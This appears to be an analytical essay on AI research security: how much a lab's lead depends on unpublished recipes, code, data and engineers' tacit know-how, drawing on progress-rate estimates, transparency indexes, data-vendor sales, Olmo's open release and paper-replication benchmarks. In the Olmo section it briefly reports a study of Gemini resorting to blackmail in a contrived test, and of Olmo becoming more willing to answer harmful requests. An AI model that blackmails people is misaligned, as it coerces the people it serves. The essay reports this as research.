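A company can keep its weights on a few servers and watch for large data transfers. R1's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, and a thief would have to copy most of them to steal the model. The 28% limit is harder to protect because an engineer can remember it. The company also can't easily restrict it to a handful of people, because those who run the training need it every day. Securing one copy does little good if the same insight is also in the code, an internal document and an engineer's memory.

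Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their 2025 workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all current language models, was simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The researchers also propose five levels of protection.

A small secret, like a published paper, helps only a group equipped to apply it, but to such a group an insight can be more useful than a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. A rival that learned of this method before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a ready-made model.

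### What a lead is worth

A better recipe lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute, which gives us a way to put a rough number on a lead. Ho and colleagues estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that rate holds, a developer whose methods are *L* months ahead has an advantage of

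2^(*L*/8)

At that rate, a rival whose methods are three months behind needs 1.3 times as much compute to get the same model, one six months behind needs 1.7 times as much, and one twelve months behind needs 2.8 times as much. If the leader spends $100 million on compute for a training run, a rival six months behind would have to spend about $168 million. That is a serious handicap, but a rival with money and access to chips can overcome it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for the leading models grows about fivefold a year, which is a factor of 1.7 in about four months.

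The calculation applies to a lead in everything that makes training more efficient, so a single secret accounts for only part of the gain. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was hard to match for eight weeks. A lead of that length in every part of its recipe would have made its training about 1.2 times as efficient as its competitors'. DeepSeek wasn't ahead in every part, so its gain from reinforcement learning alone was smaller.

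Other estimates of the rate are similar. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites, alongside the eight-month figure, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold progress a year, or a halving every six months. It also cites *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which estimated about threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months. But *The Price of Progress* studied the cost of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, whereas Ho and colleagues studied what it takes to train them. Those two rates could easily have differed, so their agreement may be partly luck.

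Patel and Han (2026) tested this more directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total reduction of about 44 times in six years. At that rate, the compute needed halves every 13 months.

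That is much slower than eight months, but the experiment probably misses some of the progress because it covered only pretraining and only small models. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic gains grow with training compute. Every recipe and text collection in the test was also public, so the factor of 44 measures what any reader could have gained from published work and excludes the private knowledge that makes up a company's lead.

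The value of a lead depends heavily on which rate is right:

| Compute needed halves every | Basis | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | Patel and Han's small models | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 months | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | Amodei's guess | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 months | Twice the rate of Ho and colleagues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

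The last row illustrates what would happen if progress had doubled in speed. Several recent measurements suggest that progress has sped up, although none of them measures algorithms alone.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI found that capabilities improved roughly two to three times faster once reasoning models arrived. One of its four measures showed no change in pace, possibly because it allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure was 1.4 across models from all developers. Such scores rise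 with compute spending as well as with better methods, so they can't simply replace the eight months in the formula.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of 13 of these models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

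A six-month lead amounted to 0.011 on this scale at the old rate and amounts to 0.078 at the new one. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the new rate lasted, a rival six months behind in pretraining would be behind by about as much as GPT-3.5 was behind GPT-4.

There are good reasons to doubt that the steep stretch will last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up its pretraining in those two years. gw suggests that the steep stretch reflects a backlog of ordinary human research and delayed spending arriving together. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than an established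 one, and it seems the simpler one. It would also mean that the value of a leak depends a lot on its date, since someone who obtained Spud's recipe in early 2026 would have received two years of OpenAI's work at once.

The measurement has problems too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The article presents this as doubtful but possible. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a long written answer, which the loss does not capture.

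Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything a company does to a model afterwards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss barely changed from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in late 2025, though its models became far more capable. A rival that had copied only OpenAI's pretraining would have missed most of what made the models better.

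A halving time of eight months is therefore still a reasonable middle assumption for training efficiency, and four to six months is plausible for a laboratory that is now moving quickly. Even the higher values may understate some secrets, because the formula assumes that more compute can replace a recipe. That holds for a method that reduces the compute that training needs, but not for one without which training fails. In the plain GRPO run, the model's answers became nearly identical, and more of the same training might not have helped much. Patel and Han make a similar point about pretraining, where much of the research has gone into stopping very large runs from breaking down. A company can't replace those fixes simply by buying 1.7 times as many chips.

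### Publishing results without methods

Companies seem to have concluded that their methods are worth protecting. OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture in its 2020 paper but left GPT-4's out of the 2023 report, citing "the competitive landscape". *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses this example in a survey of what developers keep secret, including architecture, training methods, datasets and the procedures for producing answers. FlashAttention shows why training details are worth hiding. It reorganised one part of a model's calculations, and its inventors reported a speedup of up to 7.6 times. They published the method, but a company that had found it first would have had an obvious reason to keep it secret.

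Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may hide its training data for reasons other than competition, such as private or embarrassing material in the data or the risk of copyright claims. Some secrecy that looks like protecting a technological lead is probably legal caution.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. The researchers had changed some questions and added new companies, so part of the fall reflects a harder test, but there was little sign that companies were disclosing more.

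OpenAI's loss record reveals more than that. Pachocki acknowledged that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to pass a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In December Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*) and said that laboratories rarely share such data.

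Neither company explained how it had lowered its loss, but rivals can still learn something from the curves. OpenAI's curve shows that pretraining began to produce larger gains again in 2026 after years of small ones, that a loss of about 0.76 is achievable, and that a model at that level started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. But rivals can't place their own models on the curve, because OpenAI measured the loss on private code, and models that divide text into tokens differently get different scores.

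A company may withhold methods even when it lets outsiders publish results about its research. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and examined data on training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing the information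 they removed.

Anthropic's explanation is believable, but the company also decides what counts as confidential and has an interest in how the assessment reads. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report. Outsiders have much less information for checking its judgement, so they have to trust METR on a question that matters a great deal to them.

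### Independent discovery

Keeping a recipe secret makes sense only if rivals would not soon discover it themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an insight can lose its value when something better replaces it or another group discovers it, which can take weeks to years.

The R1 reproductions are strong evidence for the short end of that range. ByteDance, StepFun and others worked on the problem at once, overcame it within a few months and published their solutions with code, which American researchers could use for free. The company that had kept the details secret was Chinese, and so were most of the groups that first filled them in.

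Cases like DeepSeek's R1 probably make secrets look more short-lived than they are, because we hear about the tricks that other groups rediscover and publish, but not the ones that only one company knows. R1's reinforcement learning was also easy to reproduce. DeepSeek had named the algorithm, described the rewards and published scores for a model that anyone could download, so other groups knew what to aim for and when they had reached it.

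Some evidence suggests that a lead in a whole recipe can last longer. In a late-2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, Anthropic needed about a year longer than OpenAI to get the full benefit, even though it is one of the best-staffed laboratories in the world and DeepSeek's paper and the DAPO repairs were public for most of that year. According to Bot Mutiny, however, METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to help from AI, though it is very unsure of that figure and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

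Both views can be right, because rivals may need only weeks or months to work around a particular omission while the company that made it keeps finding improvements and stays ahead overall. In that case, a thief would gain modestly from stealing one secret and much more from stealing new ones continually.

AI may also shorten the time that training methods stay secret. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whom Patel and Han cite, thinks many past improvements in training data were the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training models on different texts and comparing the results. The DAPO team found its fixes in much the same way. A company with enough compute could have AI agents start working out what a rival's paper left out as soon as it was published, although the rival would also have agents looking for the next improvement.

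## Unpublished code and data

Most AI projects withhold some code or data when they publish, though often for mundane reasons. A rival can often find a missing setting by trial and error, but has to rebuild, buy or steal a missing dataset.

### The files that stay behind

The table is a rough guide for large language models. Infrastructure code spreads a training run over thousands of chips and restarts it when something breaks. Human feedback is either people's judgements of a model's answers or answers that people wrote themselves. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a shopping website, where a model practises tasks and software scores the results.

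| File | Usual holder | What a rival would gain | Cost of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and data-processing code | Whoever did the research | Details the paper skips | Days to months of engineering |
| Infrastructure code | Large companies | Fewer crashed runs and idle chips | High, and only a big cluster can test it |
| Raw data | Anyone, for web text; one company, for its users' data | Little from web text, more from user data | Low for web text; user data may be impossible to replace |
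| Cleaned data | The developer | A better model for the same compute | Many trial runs |
| Human feedback | The developer and its suppliers | Expert answers and users' preferences | Mostly wages |
| Reinforcement learning environments | The developer and its suppliers | Practice in particular skills | From about $20,000 for a simple one |
| Private test sets | Evaluators and developers | Inflated scores, or a good yardstick | Experts' time |
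| Logs of failed runs | The developer | Experiments it can skip | The compute those runs used |

Patel and Han found that better data saved more compute than better models, so cleaned data are probably the most valuable unpublished files. Anyone can copy text from the public web, but finding out which pages to keep takes many experiments. Outsiders cannot get some raw data at all. Bucknall and colleagues point out that Meta has its users' Facebook and Instagram posts and Google has YouTube, and that either company would give up an advantage by sharing this data.

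Infrastructure code is harder to value. It saves its owner a lot of money on a large cluster, but companies usually write it around their own hardware, so a thief with different chips would have to rewrite much of it.

Evaluators hide test questions to keep them out of training data. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the "semi-private" version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and not on the fully secret one. A rival that had the questions could inflate its scores without improving its model, which might mislead customers or a government trying to measure the gap between countries. A company's internal tests are more useful to a competitor, because engineers use them to decide which of two training recipes to keep.

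Papers rarely report failed runs. The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes two failed approaches, but a large laboratory's logs must contain hundreds. A rival without those logs can learn the same lessons only by repeating the failures.

### Data that rivals can buy

Human feedback and environments have a market price. Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay teachers, engineers and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan a task to show an AI system how they would do their work, according to Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). At 300 yuan each, 100,000 examples would cost 30 million yuan, or a little over $4 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

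Environments can cost much more in total. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling them and put the price of a copied website at about $20,000. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these, which comes to several million dollars. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Some American suppliers also sell to Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises investigations by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. It got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of labelling. ChinaTalk saw data indicating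 that the American supplier Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

According to Mercor's own guide, its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks and used them to train one of Alibaba's open Qwen models, whose score on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. (Mercor sells this kind of work, and the guide doesn't mention a sale to Alibaba.) EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis believes another supplier, Surge AI, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. If so, some of the progress that US officials attribute to distillation may have come from environments that American companies sold openly.

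A supplier with customers in both the United States and China can also carry information between them. ChinaTalk found that suppliers may adapt or reuse environments, so a Chinese buyer might learn which skills an American laboratory has been training for. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two other data companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor's sales to China. Mercor's head denied that it was helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics compete with Mercor, so their complaint needs better evidence.

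Environments may also get cheaper to build. On 1 December 2026, Ai2 released a small research agent it trained entirely in simulated search environments. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes the software that generates these environments automatically, and Ai2 also published the code and data.

### How often papers come with code

For ordinary research, the best recent figures come from Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*. They studied 55,377 papers from five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. Their software looked for a link to code in each paper and tried to download it, and a language model then judged what the files contained. Their counts for 2025 give these shares:

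| Conference | Papers accepted | Any code | Training code | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 2,872 | 44% | 39% | 26% |
| ICCV | 2,701 | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| ICLR | 3,827 | 51% | 45% | 22% |
| ICML | 3,339 | 44% | 39% | 16% |
| NeurIPS | 5,290 | 49% | 36% | 17% |

In 2025, 47% of papers had some code, up from 39% in 2021. At the four conferences that met in both 2024 and 2025, the share hardly changed, from 48.4% to 47.8%, although Hicsonmez and colleagues, who made the counts, describe a marked decline in 2025. Training code, the part a rival would want most, fell more, from 45% to 40%.

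Much of that fall came from NeurIPS, where more than 2,000 links failed to download in 2025, up from 858 the year before. Some of those links may have been bad, or the language model may have mistaken them for code. Authors also often promise code and post it late, so the newest papers may have more code available in a year or two. Still, more than half of these papers had no usable code when the researchers checked.

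Little of the missing code seems to be withheld to protect a lead. In the experience of Hicsonmez and colleagues, the usual explanations are that nobody had time to tidy the code, that its author had left, or that a company didn't want to disclose it. Only the last has to do with keeping a lead. Most of the missing code probably matters little to a rival. When authors credited earlier code they had built on, 81.5% of the credits went to the most popular fifth of the credited repositories.

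### What code adds to a paper

The studies that measure how much code helps are older and much smaller. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They excluded eight because they couldn't get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22.

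A replication team fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that came with both code and data (86%), but only five of the fifteen that came with data alone (33%). With so few papers, a gap this large would occur about one time in sixteen even if code made no difference. "Reproduced" also overstates the result, because the team finished every experiment for only three papers and judged the rest on the experiments it had completed.

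Untidy or incomplete code was nearly as useful as good code, so the state of most research code is less of a problem than it sounds. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) found that about 80% of repository authors hadn't packaged their code for others to install. Poor descriptions of the data did more harm than untidy code, for example when nobody could tell which examples were for training and which were for testing.

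Edward Raff got a better result in an earlier experiment, reported in 2019. He tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their text, without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The rate was about 85% when the original authors helped. Raff had worked on this for years and knew the methods well, while Gundersen's team had a week's work for each paper and covered a much wider range of subjects. A rival laboratory is more like Raff, so missing code mostly delays it, as it delayed the ByteDance team that needed about eight weeks to match DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

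Released code doesn't guarantee replication either. Gundersen and colleagues cite three studies in which running released code reproduced the published results in only 25% to 32% of cases. All the papers in the replication experiments also predate today's large models, for which a missing dataset or a shortage of chips may matter far more than missing code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that a company publishing a paper without code gains only a little time if the paper explains enough for others to rebuild the method, and that the paper has little scientific value if it doesn't. This is a fair point about science, but for research security a little time may be all that anyone hoped to gain. Even if nobody can reproduce the paper, rivals still learn from it that the result is possible.

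### Olmo, a fully open model

Ai2's Olmo models show how much an ordinary open-weight release leaves out. Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the current large models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters (learned numbers), in November 2025, with an improved version 3.1 in December. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* added five much smaller models on 30 November 2026. Beyond what usually comes with open weights, Ai2 publishes:

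- the full training data, which for Olmo 3 is a 5.9-trillion-token collection called Dolma 3
- the code for training the models
- checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training (1,707 of them for Olmicro)
- the pairs of better and worse answers used to shape Olmo 3's behaviour
- evaluation results and training logs, and for Olmicro the shorter experiments that compared designs

The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry confirms that the data for the 32-billion-parameter base model are public and that Ai2 documents how it used them.

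Outsiders have mostly used these files to find out why a model behaves as it does. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, investigated why Olmo had become more willing to answer harmful requests after training on the paired answers. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. With the same method, Goodfire also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish, a change nobody would have thought to test for.

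In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked where a model's understanding of people comes from. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, they sampled 5.68 million of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion documents and estimated how much each had influenced Olmo's answers. Stories, customer support and other writing full of dialogue had the most influence on its answers to social questions. Making the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents lowered its score on those questions more than making it unlearn random documents from the same category.

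Google, a much larger company, has also benefited. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared Google's Gemini with Olmo to find out why Gemini confused dates and, in a contrived test, resorted to blackmail. It concluded that both behaviors came largely from the older model whose answers Gemini had trained on. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data didn't remove the behavior, but using a different model to answer them did.

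None of these groups could have done this work with Olmo's weights alone. A rival that only wanted a strong model would gain less from Ai2. Ai2 reported that the original Olmo 3 was still somewhat behind Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, which anyone can download. But Ai2 had used about a sixth as many training tokens, so a rival might learn something useful about efficiency from the files.

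A group that obtained unpublished code and data would need computers to use them. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one server with eight graphics chips, and the largest takes about a week on sixteen such servers. For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 ran another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips.

### Medical, defence and personal data

Some datasets need protection even if they would not help a rival's AI. A hospital's scans and notes may be of little use for training a leading language model, but if they leaked, patients could be blackmailed or lose their jobs. A diagnosis can also stay sensitive for the rest of a person's life, much longer than a training trick, which may lose its value within months. Removing names protects patients only partly, since a rare illness and a postcode may be enough to identify someone.

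Defence data can reveal what a military knows and what it is looking for. Labelled drone images, for instance, could show an adversary how much detail the cameras capture and which vehicles analysts care about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers* reports a warning from researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute that access to sensitive training data could offer insights affecting defence planning and intelligence.

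Test sets can be dangerous in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues note that questions that test a model's hacking ability may contain harmful information. ChinaTalk raised a similar concern about environments for cybersecurity or biology, but did not establish that any American supplier had sold them to China.

Keeping a dataset private may not protect its contents, because language models sometimes memorise passages of their training text and repeat them. A hospital that trains a model on patients' notes therefore has to be careful about publishing the weights too, but it can usually publish the training code without exposing any patients.

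### Journals and funders that require sharing

Withholding code and data can conflict with what journals and funders expect. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Turing Institute researchers found academic journals often reject papers submitted without data and code. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began requiring grant applicants to submit a plan for managing and sharing their data, which may limit sharing for legal, ethical or technical reasons.

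The big AI conferences have looser rules. The NeurIPS checklist, which *probly* (2026) reproduces, encourages authors to release code but allows them to answer "No". Reviewers can't reject a paper for lacking code unless the code is central to it, as with a new benchmark. Among the venues Hicsonmez and colleagues list, the database conference VLDB requires code, and so does the security conference ASIACCS unless authors have a valid reason to withhold it. An AI researcher with a security concern can therefore usually publish without the files, while a medical researcher who uses AI may have to argue for an exception.

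Gundersen and colleagues want authors to share code and data by default and to justify anything they withhold. They suggest that conferences might reject papers that give poor reasons, but accept that privacy often prevents sharing in medicine. The directors of Stanford's AI institute, HAI, go further in *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025). They argue that universities should invest in open data and open models because companies are withdrawing from open science.

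Security is harder than privacy to assess as a reason for withholding code or data. A reviewer can see why a hospital won't post its patients' records, but can seldom tell whether training code would help a foreign laboratory. A university that withholds the code may also make it subject to export law.

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a compromise in which authors give reviewers their experiment logs instead of their code, and the conference later posts the logs online. They believe the logs raise hardly any security issues. That is probably true of most university papers, but the logs for a leading company's model would contain much of what the company now leaves out of its reports: the training settings, the size of the dataset, an estimate of the computation, and the loss at each stage.

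They also consider a secure server, run by a third party, that would let reviewers check a result without seeing the program. The server would run an author's private code and report whether the results matched the paper. They think it would cost too much to build and maintain any time soon.

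## Know-how carried by people

A rival with all of a laboratory's code, data and logs would still need people who knew how to use them. Much of what a good engineer knows is tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down or that nobody could fully write down. People pass it on mainly by working together.

### The laser that wouldn't lase

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognise a friend's face among a thousand others, but we usually can't explain how.

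In the early 1970s, several groups were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser first built in Quebec. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how the knowledge spread from one group to another in *The TEA Set* (1974). He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who worked from written articles alone failed. Their devices looked like lasers but produced no beam.

People who had only the circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long. A long wire has a high inductance, which slows the current, and this laser needs a very fast pulse. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a complicated metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram was correct, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires should be. Builders succeeded only after contact with a group whose laser worked, and some failed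 even then.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons design in 1995, in the *American Journal of Sociology*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that they defined explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people haven't put into words or symbols, and perhaps can't.

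The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected making enough plutonium or enriched uranium to be the hard part. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons designers retired without training successors, the ability to design weapons could fade even if the documents survived.

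Most later nuclear states took longer to build a bomb than the Manhattan Project did, although they knew from the start that one would work. That fits the argument that know-how is carried by people, but those countries also had less money and industry, which would have slowed them anyway.

### Which kinds exist in AI

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, which the table applies to AI.

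| Kind | Why it stays unwritten | Example in AI | How an outsider could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People keep it secret, think it obvious, or don't realise that others need it | A data filter that the whole team uses and no paper mentions | Asking, reading related code, trial and error |
| Somatic | It is a skill of the body, like riding a bicycle | Very little, outside chip factories and server repairs | Physical practice |
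| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes as the community does | A sense of which results are convincing and which ideas are stale | Working in the community |

The laser builders' problem was relational, since someone could have told them about the wire. Collective knowledge is harder to pass on. Taber, who reviewed the book, explains that Collins locates it in society, where individuals draw on it.

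AI research leaves less room for tacit knowledge than laser building did, because its main product is software, which can be copied exactly, whereas a copied laser may not work. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 can use it to solve equations without contacting the people who trained it. That contact would matter to a group that wanted to train the next model.

Some of what those people know doesn't fit neatly into the table. An engineer's feel for a training run comes from practice, as a bodily skill does, but it involves watching numbers on a screen, so it is closer to Polanyi's example of recognising a face.

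### Meta's logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Few companies have published a logbook like this. The training run used 992 graphics chips for about two months. According to Meta's paper on the model, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to take more than 100 machines out of service.

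Sometimes the loss, which should fall steadily during training, shot up. The team usually responded by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model, lowering the learning rate (how far each update moves the model's numbers) and resuming training. To choose which copy to use, the team learned to check the scaling factor that stops small values from vanishing in low-precision arithmetic, and the size of the numbers coming out of the model's last layer. A good restart point was one where the scaling factor was still healthy and the last layer's numbers later shrank. Other attempts failed, including a switch to a simpler training algorithm, which the team reversed when progress stalled.

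Anyone can now read the logbook, so some of the know-how is no longer tacit. But an engineer in the middle of a run has to decide whether a strange curve comes from a broken chip, a bad batch of text or a setting that was wrong weeks ago, and delay is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving Meta's cluster idle would cost about $2,000 an hour, and leaving a cluster of 100,000 chips idle would cost $200,000 an hour. The logbook is also old. It describes how a team rescued a 2022 model on 2022 hardware, while a current reinforcement learning run can fail in quite different ways.

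Another skill is judging which results from small experiments will hold at scale. Laboratories test ideas on small models because large runs cost too much, and many improvements shrink or vanish when the model grows. Suppose a laboratory has 40 changes that helped a small model, that ten of them would also help a large one, and that it can afford to try five at full size. Choosing at random, it would find 1.25 good ones on average, while a researcher whose choices were right 60% of the time would find three.

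Researchers also know what not to try. Someone who has seen an idea fail repeatedly can save a new employer months of work by saying so, and may not think of that knowledge as a secret. California, where many of the leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies there, but it protects particular secrets and leaves people free to use their general skills.

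### How well AI agents replicate papers

AI agents can now do part of what a rival would once have hired an experienced person to do. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference without seeing the authors' code. Each paper's authors helped break its replication into small requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, and a language model did the grading.

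The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with, or studying for, doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. o1 led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The people and the agents also had a page of clarifications from the papers' authors. A foreign laboratory wouldn't normally get that, so they had some know-how that a paper leaves out.

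The newest scores are much higher, but they come from a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the grader reads the code and nobody runs it. In an August 2026 model card, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0% for its own Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. o1 scored 43.4% on that version in 2025, with a different model as grader. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions. The September 2026 survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* found no later results for the comparison with people. Agents can now write code that appears to do nearly everything in a paper, but the new scores don't show whether it gives the right results.

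Other tests do run the code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) took one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and gave agents whatever files had been released with the paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four agents, reproduced 41% of the results when code, data and weights were all available, 27% without the weights, and 12% without the code. Without the code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better, at 15%. This is roughly what we would expect if missing files matter. But the agents also failed on most papers that came with everything, so missing know-how can't be the only obstacle. The most common mistake was writing out the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The study tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and its figures probably understate what the best agents can do.

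*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) included newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its tests on 93 papers, mostly from fields such as antenna design, optics and chemistry. GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the marks on average but fully reproduced only 13 papers. Across the ten agents, marks were lowest for showing that the finished experiment supported the paper's claim. Several agents ended up in much the same position as Collins's laser builders. They built working simulations of a smartphone antenna, but the simulated antenna didn't perform as the paper reported.

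### Recovering what papers leave out

Li, Wang and colleagues set out to recover tacit knowledge directly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, start from the fact that a paper's authors leave out what their colleagues already know, and that much of it is in the code of related papers. Their system, PaperRepro, works like this:

1. It takes the works a paper cites that have public code, has several language models rank them by relevance, and keeps the closest ones.
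2. It compares the paper with each of these works, component by component, and decides what it can reuse, what it must adapt and what it must write from scratch.
3. It runs the program, reads the errors and scores, and makes repairs.
4. It adds tricks of the trade that it has collected by reproducing groups of similar papers. It keeps a trick only if the trick recurs in at least half of a group and improves results on papers held back for checking.

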